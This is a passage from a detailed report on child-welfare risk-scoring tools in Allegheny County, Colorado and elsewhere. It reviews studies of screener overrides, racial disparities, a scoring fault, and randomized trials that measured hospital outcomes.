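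Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault was more likely to make the scores shown to staff too high for White children than for Black children, whose scores tended to be too low. At the same shown score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child, which could easily be mistaken for bias among the screeners. The gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the errors. A gap of 5.5 points remained in 2019, after the county had fixed the fault, and it disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for differences in the allegations and other details of the referrals.

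### Experienced and newer screeners

Many of the screeners in the 2020 study had learned the job before the AFST existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might be why the screeners coped with wrong scores, and asked whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior staff had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, the 16 junior staff had started after the launch and handled at least 300, and the other 49 were temporary or occasional staff.

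Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones. After adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor, the researchers found that each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones. Senior screeners investigated more often at any given score, by about 6 percentage points at a score of 13. Supervisors said they sometimes give experienced screeners the more complex cases, which might explain part of this gap.

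Experience made no detectable difference to how screeners handled wrong scores. When the score was too low and no default applied, senior, junior and temporary screeners were all about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same score was right. This is reassuring for a job with high turnover. But the junior staff had worked alongside senior ones, and an office where nobody has screened without a model might do worse.

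None of the three groups did much to correct scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff find these errors harder to detect, or that they worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. It is probably easier to find an old referral that the score did not account for than to be sure that a score is too high.

The link between score and decision became much stronger after the repair. For referrals about Black and White children, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 percentage points in the rest of 2019. Staff may have trusted the score more once it agreed with the records in front of them. But the county had also switched to version 2 of the model a few months earlier, which took account of the type of allegation, so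 the stronger link can't be attributed to the repair alone.

### What caseworkers say about the scores

Records of decisions don't show why people made them. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a blog post by a co-author of a study of Allegheny County's staff, quotes one worker as saying that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that predicts placement may give that record weight because it can be informative about the next two years, but a screener considering whether a child is safe tonight has reason to set it aside.

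*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such reasoning. It analyzes verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 from a model that the county had developed with the AFST's Auckland researchers. Like the AFST, this model predicts removal within two years, but it came with no screen-in default. The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a provisional decision before looking at any score. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral.

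Teams moved on when the score matched their decision. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite, you're good." The researchers never saw a team question a matching score.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another team found an 8 uninformative. The screen also showed the share of children at each score whom the model expected to enter foster care, but the teams discussed only the score. That share was below 5 percent at a score of 8 and 35 percent at 20, so an 8 indicated low risk. As with the AFST, the middle of the scale is much closer in actual risk to the bottom than to the top.

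They argued with a score mainly when it contradicted them, and then they usually looked for faults in the model instead of reopening the decision. They gave three kinds of explanation:

- **Too much history.** One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. Caseworkers also expected the model to miss new trouble, such as a parent drinking after a divorce.
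- **Too much weight on particular facts.** A team suspected that a score was high "probably because of the alcohol", although the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- **Missing context.** The model could not know that a family already had a social worker, or that the child didn't stay overnight with the parent named in old allegations.

Some of these objections were sound, since the model did leave out the current report. Others were guesses, because the caseworkers had only three hours of training, which did not cover technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records, so these caseworkers couldn't reliably say what the score had left out.

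The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. Both changed from closing the referral to investigating it, after scores of 16 and 20. Across the transcripts, scores and decisions had no statistically significant relationship, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The wider trial of the tool also found modest effects. Caseworkers showed little sign of resenting the tool or feeling threatened by it. In one meeting, however, a team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score", so a score can put pressure on staff even without a formal default.

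These caseworkers had only just started using the tool, they knew that researchers were recording them, and the county has since updated the model. In Allegheny, by contrast, one screener usually handles each call, and there is a default for the highest scores. But Allegheny's screeners also record their own ratings before they see the score.

### When human review can catch an error

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to overrule a model can protect families from its mistakes. This holds for the fault in Allegheny, at least for scores that were too low, but conditions there made mistakes easier to catch. The error was in the tool's copy of the data, and the correct data was in another system that screeners already used. Screeners had also spoken to the caller, and each call took 25 to 35 minutes from first questions to finished report, which left time to look things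 up.

Screeners cannot detect some errors. If the database lacks a family's history, perhaps because the family has just moved from another state, the screener is missing the same facts as the model. A screener also cannot detect an error in what the scores mean, such as the miscalibration by race in the 2018 audit, by reading one family's file, however carefully, because the error appears only when someone compares the outcomes of hundreds of families.

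Results are worse when reviewers know less. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an experiment in which online workers, with no training and no other file to consult, used a risk score to make predictions about criminal defendants. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't judge the accuracy of either the score or their own predictions. Professionals can also fail to correct errors, as in a study of Maryland courts cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow ones that were too low. Allegheny's screeners did nearly the reverse, catching scores that were too low but not those that were too high. Even experienced reviewers may therefore catch errors in only one direction, and it is hard to predict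 which.

De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing screeners the facts behind each score would be a good safeguard. A screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" for a family she knew had been referred before might have reported the fault in the first week. But a summary might also have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the original records, and they would then have missed anything the summary left out.

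Screeners who set aside strange scores solved the problem for individual families, but this did not get the tool repaired quickly. The fault lasted two and a half years, during which county leaders received monthly reports on the tool's performance. To find a fault like this, an agency has to check the data going into the model, for example by comparing how often "earlier referrals" is zero in live use and in the training records. It could also ask staff to record why they disagree with a score and have someone read all the answers together.

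Screeners' independence protected families from the fault, but it also limits how much good the tool can do. When screeners form their own view first and rarely change it, the score has little effect on their decisions, whether it is right or wrong. If a county pushes them to rely on the score more, through stricter defaults or closer supervision, it should expect them to catch fewer wrong scores.

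## Whether the Allegheny tool widened or narrowed racial gaps

Published studies of the AFST seem to conflict on whether it widened or narrowed racial gaps. Two groups of researchers found that the gap between Black and White children in the county's screening decisions narrowed after it adopted the tool. A third found that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions staff actually made. Most of the conflict arises because the groups made different comparisons.

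In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues published figures for both comparisons in the study that the GroupLens blog post describes. The figures cover children in neglect referrals that staff were free to close.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
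| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| The tool alone (simulated, August 2016 to May 2018) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 points |

The racial gap was slightly smaller when staff had the tool than when they didn't, and less than half of what it would have been if the tool had decided alone. A county deciding whether to adopt a tool like this needs to compare staff decisions with and without it. The comparison with the tool deciding alone matters if the county is considering that option or pressing staff to follow the tool more closely.

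### The evaluation the county commissioned

The county hired Stanford researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince to evaluate the first version of the tool. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children on neglect referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the four months in between, when the tool could not score many families.

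The evaluators used regressions to adjust for changes in the kinds of families referred. They also used interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the monthly figures before a change and another to those after it, then checks whether the level jumped or the slope changed. This helps when a rate was already falling, because in a simple comparison of before-and-after averages the earlier decline would look like an effect of the tool. But the method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. The county's human services department, in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), calls the methods less robust than a randomized trial.

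Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within two months. They counted a screen-out as accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time. By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate when the agency introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded. For Black children, it faded faster than for White children, and overall there was no significant increase.

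The accuracy of screen-outs may have fallen slightly, mostly for children aged 4 to 6. When the county introduced the tool, it also lowered the age limit for automatic preliminary home visits from under 7 to under 4, so a household no longer got a visit just for having a child aged 4 to 6.

The tool was also supposed to make screeners more consistent. Only 11 screeners had handled enough referrals in both periods to compare, and the differences between them did not change significantly. The researchers thought the sample was probably too small to detect a change.

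The results on workload are less favorable to the tool than those in the table above. Before the launch, the share of children investigated had been falling, and faster for Black children. After the launch, the decline largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children. On these figures, the gap had already been closing, and the tool may have interrupted that. However, the trend comes from only 19 months of data, soon after Pennsylvania changed its reporting law, so it is a weak guide to what would have happened without the tool.

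*Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), a press release from Allegheny County, reported better accuracy and smaller racial gaps, but the gain in accuracy had not lasted for Black children. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group that opposes these models, agreed that the gap had narrowed at one decision point but objected to how that happened. The objection is understandable, because the lasting increase in the evaluation was in the share of investigated White children whose families faced further action or another referral.

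In their 2023 follow-up, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021, when a later version of the tool was in use. Racial gaps in the immediate decisions generally narrowed. In the 180 days after those decisions, some gaps narrowed and others widened. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

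### What the tool would have done alone

The simulated policy in the GroupLens study screens in every child with a score of 15 or more and screens out the rest. The researchers chose 15 because the tool's display labeled those scores "high risk" and because that cutoff would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. A cutoff of 15 also produces nearly the widest racial gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20. Staff decisions were more racially equal than the tool's at every cutoff the researchers tried, but the difference was usually smaller than at 15.

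The simulation used version 1 of the tool, which still included the re-referral model that over-represented Black children. A simulation with a later version might show a smaller gap.

The study credits staff with reducing the disparity in the tool's recommendations. Its figures show how often they departed from those recommendations. They closed referrals for 22.3 percent of all Black children where the tool would have investigated, compared with 17.6 percent of all White children. In the other direction, they investigated 13.1 percent of Black children and about 19.5 percent of White children whom the tool would have screened out. (The text of the study has 29.5 percent for the last figure, but only 19.5 fits its totals.)

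These percentages make it look as though staff were deliberately offsetting the tool. But the tool recommended investigation for far more Black children, so staff had more chances to overrule it in that direction. Dividing by the number of recommendations gives a different picture:

| The tool's recommendation | Black children investigated | White children investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 69% | 65% |
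| Screen out | 45% | 40% |

The racial gap in investigation rates shrank because staff followed the tool's scores only loosely. Whatever the tool recommended, they were still somewhat more likely to investigate a Black child than a White child. If they had investigated Black and White children at the same rate for each recommendation, the gap would have been about 5 percentage points instead of 9. The researchers compared staff decisions with corrected scores, many of which staff had not seen because of the scoring fault, so some of the mismatch was not disagreement with the tool.

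The comparison is weak evidence that staff were correcting for racial bias. It also doesn't show that they treated Black families unfairly, because staff knew the allegations, which the first version of the tool ignored, and the referrals may have differed in seriousness.

Researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 and found several other possible reasons for the disagreements. Staff often thought the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies, and too low if they used private services. In one case, a boy's family had a score of 20, but the screener saw no use in investigating because he was already in custody. In another, the score was only 11, but a screener recommended investigating a mother reported for drug use because the report also mentioned young children, truancy and untreated dental problems.

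Seven of the 13 said they did not base decisions on race. Five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had affected what they were reading, for example when a caller might have mistaken harsh language for abuse. One screener, reviewing the case of a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, believed his dentist had not reported the family because the boy was White. A supervisor said the racial gap had narrowed without that being the intention.

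These accounts help explain how staff think, but they can't establish why the gap was smaller in 2016 to 2018. The interviews took place three years after the data ended, and the researchers showed staff the racial figures before asking about them.

The study also compared accuracy, counting an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone referred the child again within two months. A screen-out was correct if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for staff, but its accuracy differed more by race, by 13.5 percentage points compared with 5.4 for staff. Staff said they were mainly trying to judge whether a child was safe now, rather than predict these outcomes. The measure also assumes that the same things would have happened to the child if the tool had made the decision, which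 the researchers acknowledge is a problem.

### The reply that the tool never acts alone

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the simulated policy "purely theoretical" because the county designed the tool for use with human supervision. They are right about what happened in Allegheny County, where no family faced a policy under which every score of 15 led to an investigation. The 20-point gap therefore can't show that adopting the tool made screening less equal.

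The simulation is still useful as a warning. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues had in mind critics who fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision. The screen-in default already partly automates it, and newer screeners follow the scores more closely than experienced ones. Tying decisions more tightly to the score would reduce differences in how staff treat Black and White children with the same score, but it would also carry over more of the difference in the scores themselves. The overall gap could grow or shrink, depending on which effect was larger.

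### Before and after the tool

In July 2026, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan published the most detailed before-and-after comparison. It covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and excludes families who already had an open case. They classed a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as White if it named a White child and no Black children.

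They used a method called difference-in-differences. If *B* is the share of Black referrals that staff screened in and *W* is the share of White ones, with 1 for before the tool and 2 for after, the estimate is:

(*B*₂ − *B*₁) − (*W*₂ − *W*₁)

The share investigated fell by about 4.0 percentage points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for White ones, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, from 10.9 to 7.6. Anything that changes both groups' rates equally, such as a shortage of investigators, cancels out. For the same reason, the method can estimate the tool's effect on the gap but not whether it raised or lowered investigations overall.

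Rittenhouse and colleagues then used version 3 scores, which go back to 2013, to compare referrals with the same score and similar allegations, callers and children. Among these referrals, the racial gap had been 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

The change was largest among referrals that version 3 scored from 18 to 20, where the 9.2-point gap narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. The narrowing lasted in this group, but in the full sample the gap fell sharply in the first year and then rose part of the way back. The evidence is therefore stronger for a lasting effect on this group than for one on screening as a whole.

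Rittenhouse and colleagues think the screen-in default explains much of this pattern, because it applies to the highest scores. That would make sense if the default had worked as planned, but the scoring fault hid most of these defaults during the tool's first 17 months, and hiding them made little difference to how often staff investigated. The default may have mattered more after the fault was repaired, or staff may have been responding to something else introduced with the tool.

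Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the size of the racial gap varied less from one screener to another after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince could not find a gain in consistency, but the two groups measured different things. Rittenhouse and colleagues included 29 screeners, some with as few as 20 calls in a period. With so few calls, a screener's racial gap is mostly chance, so the spread could have narrowed simply because some screeners handled more calls after the launch.

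A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if Black and White children differ in the danger they face. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and White children with the same chance of entering foster care within six months if left at home, using the method Baron and colleagues had developed for Michigan. They could only calculate a range, because Allegheny's screeners do not seem to receive calls at random. The gap narrowed on this measure too, from 8.8–10.4 points before the tool to 6.2–7.2 points after it, though most of it remained. The estimate uses foster care placement as a proxy for danger, which is a problem if the county removed Black children more readily than White children.

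### What else changed in 2016

A difference-in-differences estimate measures the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap from 2010 to 2016, which makes it less likely that the gap would have narrowed without the tool. This is better evidence than the 19-month trend in the 2019 evaluation because it covers a longer period.

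They also say that, to the best of their knowledge, no other changes to screening coincided with the launch, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several. The county lowered the age limit for automatic home visits and extended the visits to home-schooled children and to families with four or more uninvestigated referrals in two years. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also took on a larger role in recommending what to do.

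Any of these could have affected Black and White families differently. For example, a visit to a family with four uninvestigated referrals might reveal a problem that staff had repeatedly missed. The narrowing is better understood as the combined effect of the tool and the new rules, which is how Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe their results.

### Removals, with abuse referrals as a control group

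Changing which families investigators visit can also change which children enter foster care. Before the tool was introduced, removal within three months of a neglect referral was 3.7 percentage points more common for Black children than for White children. After its introduction, the gap narrowed by 1.9 points, or about half.

Other efforts to reduce unequal removals could have caused this, so Rittenhouse and colleagues added abuse referrals as a control group, since the tool can't affect how the county screens them. If a new policy on removals had narrowed the racial gap everywhere, it should have narrowed after abuse referrals too. They could use abuse referrals only from 2015 on, because the county had deleted the older ones. With adjustments for the type of allegation, the caller and the children's ages, the gaps in percentage points were:

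| Racial gap in removals within three months | Before the tool | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals | 3.53 | 1.74 | −1.79 |
| Abuse referrals | 2.64 | 2.55 | −0.09 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap. The control group makes it less likely that a countywide change in removals explains the result. But it doesn't account for the new rules on home visits, because those applied only to neglect referrals.

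The 48 percent estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no reduction. The simpler comparison, which leaves out abuse referrals, is more precise and gives a similar figure. Some reduction seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

### The larger figures in the county's summary

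In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services credits the tool with cutting the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent, from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8, and the gap in removals by 73 percent, from 4.3 points to 1.2. These figures come from a June 2023 draft of the same paper. In the published version, the reductions are 65 and 48 percent.

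The removal figures differ partly because the earlier draft counted only referrals that staff had investigated. The tool changes which referrals staff investigate, so the families investigated before and after the launch differ, and a change in the racial gap among them is hard to interpret. The published paper counts removals after all neglect referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues had already reported the smaller effect on removals in a draft dated April 1, 2024, the same month the county issued its summary.

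In its table, the county also reports that the 2023 evaluation found a 100 percent reduction in the racial gap in removals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote more cautiously in their own summary that racial differences in the longer-term outcomes had generally narrowed but not disappeared.

Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 paper, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract. They still work with the county on other projects, and both have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose these ties, and the county did not commission the analysis. Rittenhouse, the lead author, did not develop the tool. The change from 83 to 65 percent counts somewhat in the paper's favor, since the developers published the less flattering figure. An analysis of the same data by an independent team would still be a better check.

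### Missed children and unnecessary investigations

A county could narrow the racial gap by making worse decisions about everyone. To check whether this happened, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a screen-out as a false negative if any child on the referral entered foster care within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, as an investigation with no removal within six months and as an investigation that confirmed none of the allegations. The figures here are per 1,000 neglect referrals, so they differ from the error rates used earlier for the model.

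| Per 1,000 neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Rittenhouse and colleagues emphasize that false negatives fell by 22 percent for White referrals and 11 percent for Black referrals. They take this as a sign that the tool mostly added high-risk White families to those investigated. But the absolute falls were nearly identical, at 3.3 per 1,000 for White referrals and 3.2 per 1,000 for Black referrals. The percentages differ mainly because false negatives were twice as common among Black referrals to begin with.

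The fall in false negatives came from the highest-risk referrals, which is consistent with staff now investigating dangerous cases that they used to close. But if the county was removing fewer children in general, fewer screened-out referrals would end in a removal even if screening had not improved. This result has no control group, because the county never screens out abuse referrals. The figures for abuse referrals imply that removals within six months fell by about a quarter for White referrals and a fifth for Black ones, although removals within three months show no such decline. At least some of the fall in false negatives could therefore have happened without any change in screening.

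The change in false positives depends on how they are defined. Investigations that ended without a removal became less common among low- and medium-risk referrals but more common among the highest-risk ones. Investigations that did not confirm maltreatment became less common at every level of risk. The first definition, like the 2018 audit's, has the weakness of counting an investigation that leads to help at home as a mistake.

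Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably left both groups better off. This conclusion would be wrong only if the extra investigations of high-risk families did more harm than all the avoided mistakes did good. They think this is unlikely because a false negative means leaving a child in a home that was bad enough to lead to a later removal. Their argument is reasonable if removals usually follow serious maltreatment. They admit that removal decisions can be biased or wrong, and that they don't know the harms and benefits of an investigation.

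### Who gains from a narrower gap

The studies disagree about whether the gap narrowed because staff investigated fewer Black families, more White families, or some of each. In the GroupLens figures, investigation rates rose by 9.3 percentage points for Black children and 11.6 for White children, so the gap narrowed even as both rates increased. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the rate fell for Black referrals and barely changed for White ones. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found a lower average rate after the launch.

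It isn't clear why the GroupLens figures differ. That study counted children instead of referrals, treated every child as screened in unless the record showed a screen-out, and used a much shorter period before the launch, any of which might contribute to the difference.

The racial gap in removals narrowed mostly because the removal rate fell for Black families. The unadjusted figures in the 2026 paper imply that the share of neglect referrals followed by a removal within three months fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black families and rose by about half a point for White families. The increase for White families was small enough to be due to chance.

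Among the highest-risk referrals, however, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations increased, mostly among White families. NCCPR's complaint applies best to this finding. If an investigation is mainly an intrusion, narrowing the gap by investigating more White families harms those families and does nothing for Black families.

Narrowing the gap by investigating more White children does nothing for a Black family that should never have been investigated. But if investigations mainly protect children, it helps White children whom staff used to leave in danger. The hospital records and the Michigan research both gave some reason to think there were such children.

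After the tool launched, staff became less likely to investigate low-risk referrals. Low-scoring Black families whose referrals are now closed avoid an investigation that would probably have ended without a removal. This is the clearest benefit to Black families in the data. It does not require investigating more White families, and it would be worthwhile even if the racial gap had not changed.

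## Field trials in Colorado, Northampton County and elsewhere

The Allegheny studies compare years with the tool to years without it, so the new rules on home visits in 2016, or anything else that changed, can distort their results. A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides which families get a score. The two groups should then be alike in every other way, so any later difference between them comes from the score or from luck. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Two other studies, without random assignment, cover a large western county and 121 counties in eight states.

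### Scores for some families and not for others

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five caseworkers and supervisors in the county meet each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. They select about 30 percent, well below the national average.

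After someone read out the caller's account, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the referral in the tool. For one group of families, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest in the household displayed most prominently. For the control group, it showed no score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. No score led to an investigation by default, and the staff did not have to consult the tool. State law also limited how closely they could follow it. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child scored 1, and they could not investigate an allegation that didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect even if the child scored 20.

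The Auckland team that developed the AFST also built this model, which likewise predicts removal within two years. They trained it on about 500,000 records from across the state, and its AUC was 0.76. The model did not use the current allegation. Staff could look up nearly everything it did use, so the score mainly saved them the work of adding up a family's history.

The tool randomly assigned whole households, identified by the mother, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. This is a large part of why the trial is informative. An earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, assigned scores by team and by day, so a family reported again on another day was assigned again. If the chance of a score were one half each time, a family with three referrals would have a seven in eight chance of being scored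 at least once, and over time few unscored families would be left to compare. The pandemic also disrupted that trial. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children. The transcripts of caseworkers' meetings discussed earlier come from the same county.

Teams in the larger trial wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one. Grimon and Mills compare everyone assigned to a score with everyone assigned to none, whether or not the team looked at it. This keeps the comparison random, but it probably understates the effect of reading a score.

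### Fewer hospital visits, with wide uncertainty

The researchers linked the children to hospital records from the whole state and counted visits from 30 days after the first referral. They left out the first month because an investigation can itself lead to medical care. They had chosen six kinds of visit in advance as possible signs of maltreatment. One visit can count in more than one row:

| Visits per 100 children | Without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
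|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

The p-value of 0.07 for injuries means that if scores made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An earlier draft of the paper reported a different estimate, a fall of 29 percent.

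None of the six differences in the table is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but all are in the same direction. Grimon and Mills combined them into a harm index that gives each kind of visit equal weight. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for families with scores (p = 0.046). They had registered the six outcomes before the trial but not a method for combining them, so they tried several other methods. The results were similar, and the weakest came from counting each relevant visit once (p = 0.10).

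Most of the improvement may come from very few children. About 1.5 percent of children were in the worst 1 percent of the harm index without scores, compared with 0.6 percent with them, a difference of around 20 children. If those 20 would otherwise have averaged about 6 standard deviations above the mean, they would account for the whole difference in the index. That is quite possible, because children in this group ranged from 2.6 to 29. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they use it to claim that the tool pays for itself. They multiply 20 children by a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child to get $1.25 million, and compare that with the cost of building and running the tool for two years, about $280,000.

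Several checks make it less likely that luck or a flaw in the trial explains the result. Adjusting for children's earlier hospital visits didn't change it. For 11 percent of the children assigned to a score, the tool was temporarily down when the team tried to use it, and those children did no better than the control group. Families with scores also didn't simply use hospitals less, since their total number of visits did not fall significantly.

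Child protection records show much less effect, with no significant change in later referrals or removals. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but either change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills take the mismatch with the hospital results as a sign that repeat referrals are a poor measure of harm, which was also Allegheny County's experience. The mismatch could equally be a reason to doubt the hospital results.

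The study is part of a research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who headed the tool's development, and her fellow developer Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The researchers thank Vaithianathan for her support, but neither developer is an author, and the hospital staff who recorded the visits had no stake in the tool.

### Why harm fell when investigations did not rise

In this trial, teams with risk scores investigated about the same share of families as teams without them, and the share barely depended on the score in either group. The scores therefore did not work in the expected way, by sending more investigators to high-scoring families. Neither the investigation rate nor the time per decision changed significantly. The preregistration in the AEA RCT Registry lists both among the primary outcomes.

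The flat pattern has plausible explanations. What the caller reports and what the law requires often matter more in screening decisions than a family's history. Many high-scoring families also already had an open case, and the county had investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score within the past year, so another visit might add little.

Grimon and Mills argue that scores changed which families the teams investigated but not how many. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 children, of whom 10 will be badly hurt if nobody steps in, and staff investigate 30 children in each group. They find 3 of the 10 in the first group, where they have no scores, and 5 in the second, where they do. If an investigation prevents the injury half the time, an average of 8.5 children are hurt in the first group and 7.5 in the second, which is 12 percent fewer with the same number of investigations.

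The main evidence for this comes from children whose referrals the teams closed without investigation. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, so if these children later had fewer hospital visits in the score group, the teams with scores must have been better at picking out the safe ones. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower than in the control group, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Investigators also recorded injuries for about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so this probably reflects a difference in the children rather than in how hard the investigators looked.

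According to the researchers, the score helped teams choose better, even though they didn't follow it, because it freed their attention. A team that no longer had to piece together a long history could spend its 10 or 15 minutes on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. In a hypothetical case, a family scores 17 because of reports from years ago. The team sees that the history is serious, stops listing old referrals and asks who has custody now. This explanation fits the finding that the improvement was concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

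The teams' notes give this explanation only modest support. Teams with scores were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words connected with time. But the time words include "past", "prior" and "history" as well as "new", "current" and "now", so talking more about old referrals would raise the count just as much as talking more about the present. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked by reminding people to think about the family's history.

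The size of the effect is harder to explain than its direction. In the invented example, a 21 percent fall in injuries would require the teams to find between 6 and 7 of the 10 children, more than twice as many as before. That would be a surprisingly large gain from a score that leaves out the allegation and that staff didn't follow. In the Douglas County transcripts, scores rarely changed a decision, though teams there looked at them only after reaching a provisional one. The teams in this trial saw the score before their discussion, so it may have influenced them more. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 21 percent, if only because noisy trials of this size tend to get attention when chance has inflated the estimate.

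### The tool on its own

Would the children have been safer still if the teams had simply followed the scores? The trial had no group in which the tool decided, because state law wouldn't allow it, so Grimon and Mills simulated one from the control group. They ranked the children by score and assumed the tool would investigate the top 30 percent. Where staff had made the same decision as the tool would have, the hospital records already gave the outcome. The other cases needed assumptions:

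- For children whom only the staff had chosen to investigate, they assumed that closing the referral would have done no harm. This favors the tool.
- For children whom only the tool would have chosen, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm.

Under realistic values, staff who had the scores did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is too weak to support the claim about efficiency in the paper's abstract, that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity". Still, the assumptions were as favorable to the tool as possible, so performing about as well as it did is a respectable result for the staff. However, the tool did not take the allegation into account. A model that did, as later versions of the AFST do, might have done better alone.

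The simulation needs fewer assumptions to estimate who would be investigated. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have made those children safer than they were when staff used the scores.

They also considered a milder change, a default like Allegheny's for the highest scores. In the control group, children who scored 20 and whose referrals the team closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A default might have caught some of them. When teams could see the scores, the figure for such children was only about 0.1, so a default would have had much less harm to prevent. Because few children score 20 and the p-value for the drop is 0.07, this result doesn't prove that defaults are useless, but it is a reason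 to test one before adopting it.

### Northampton County

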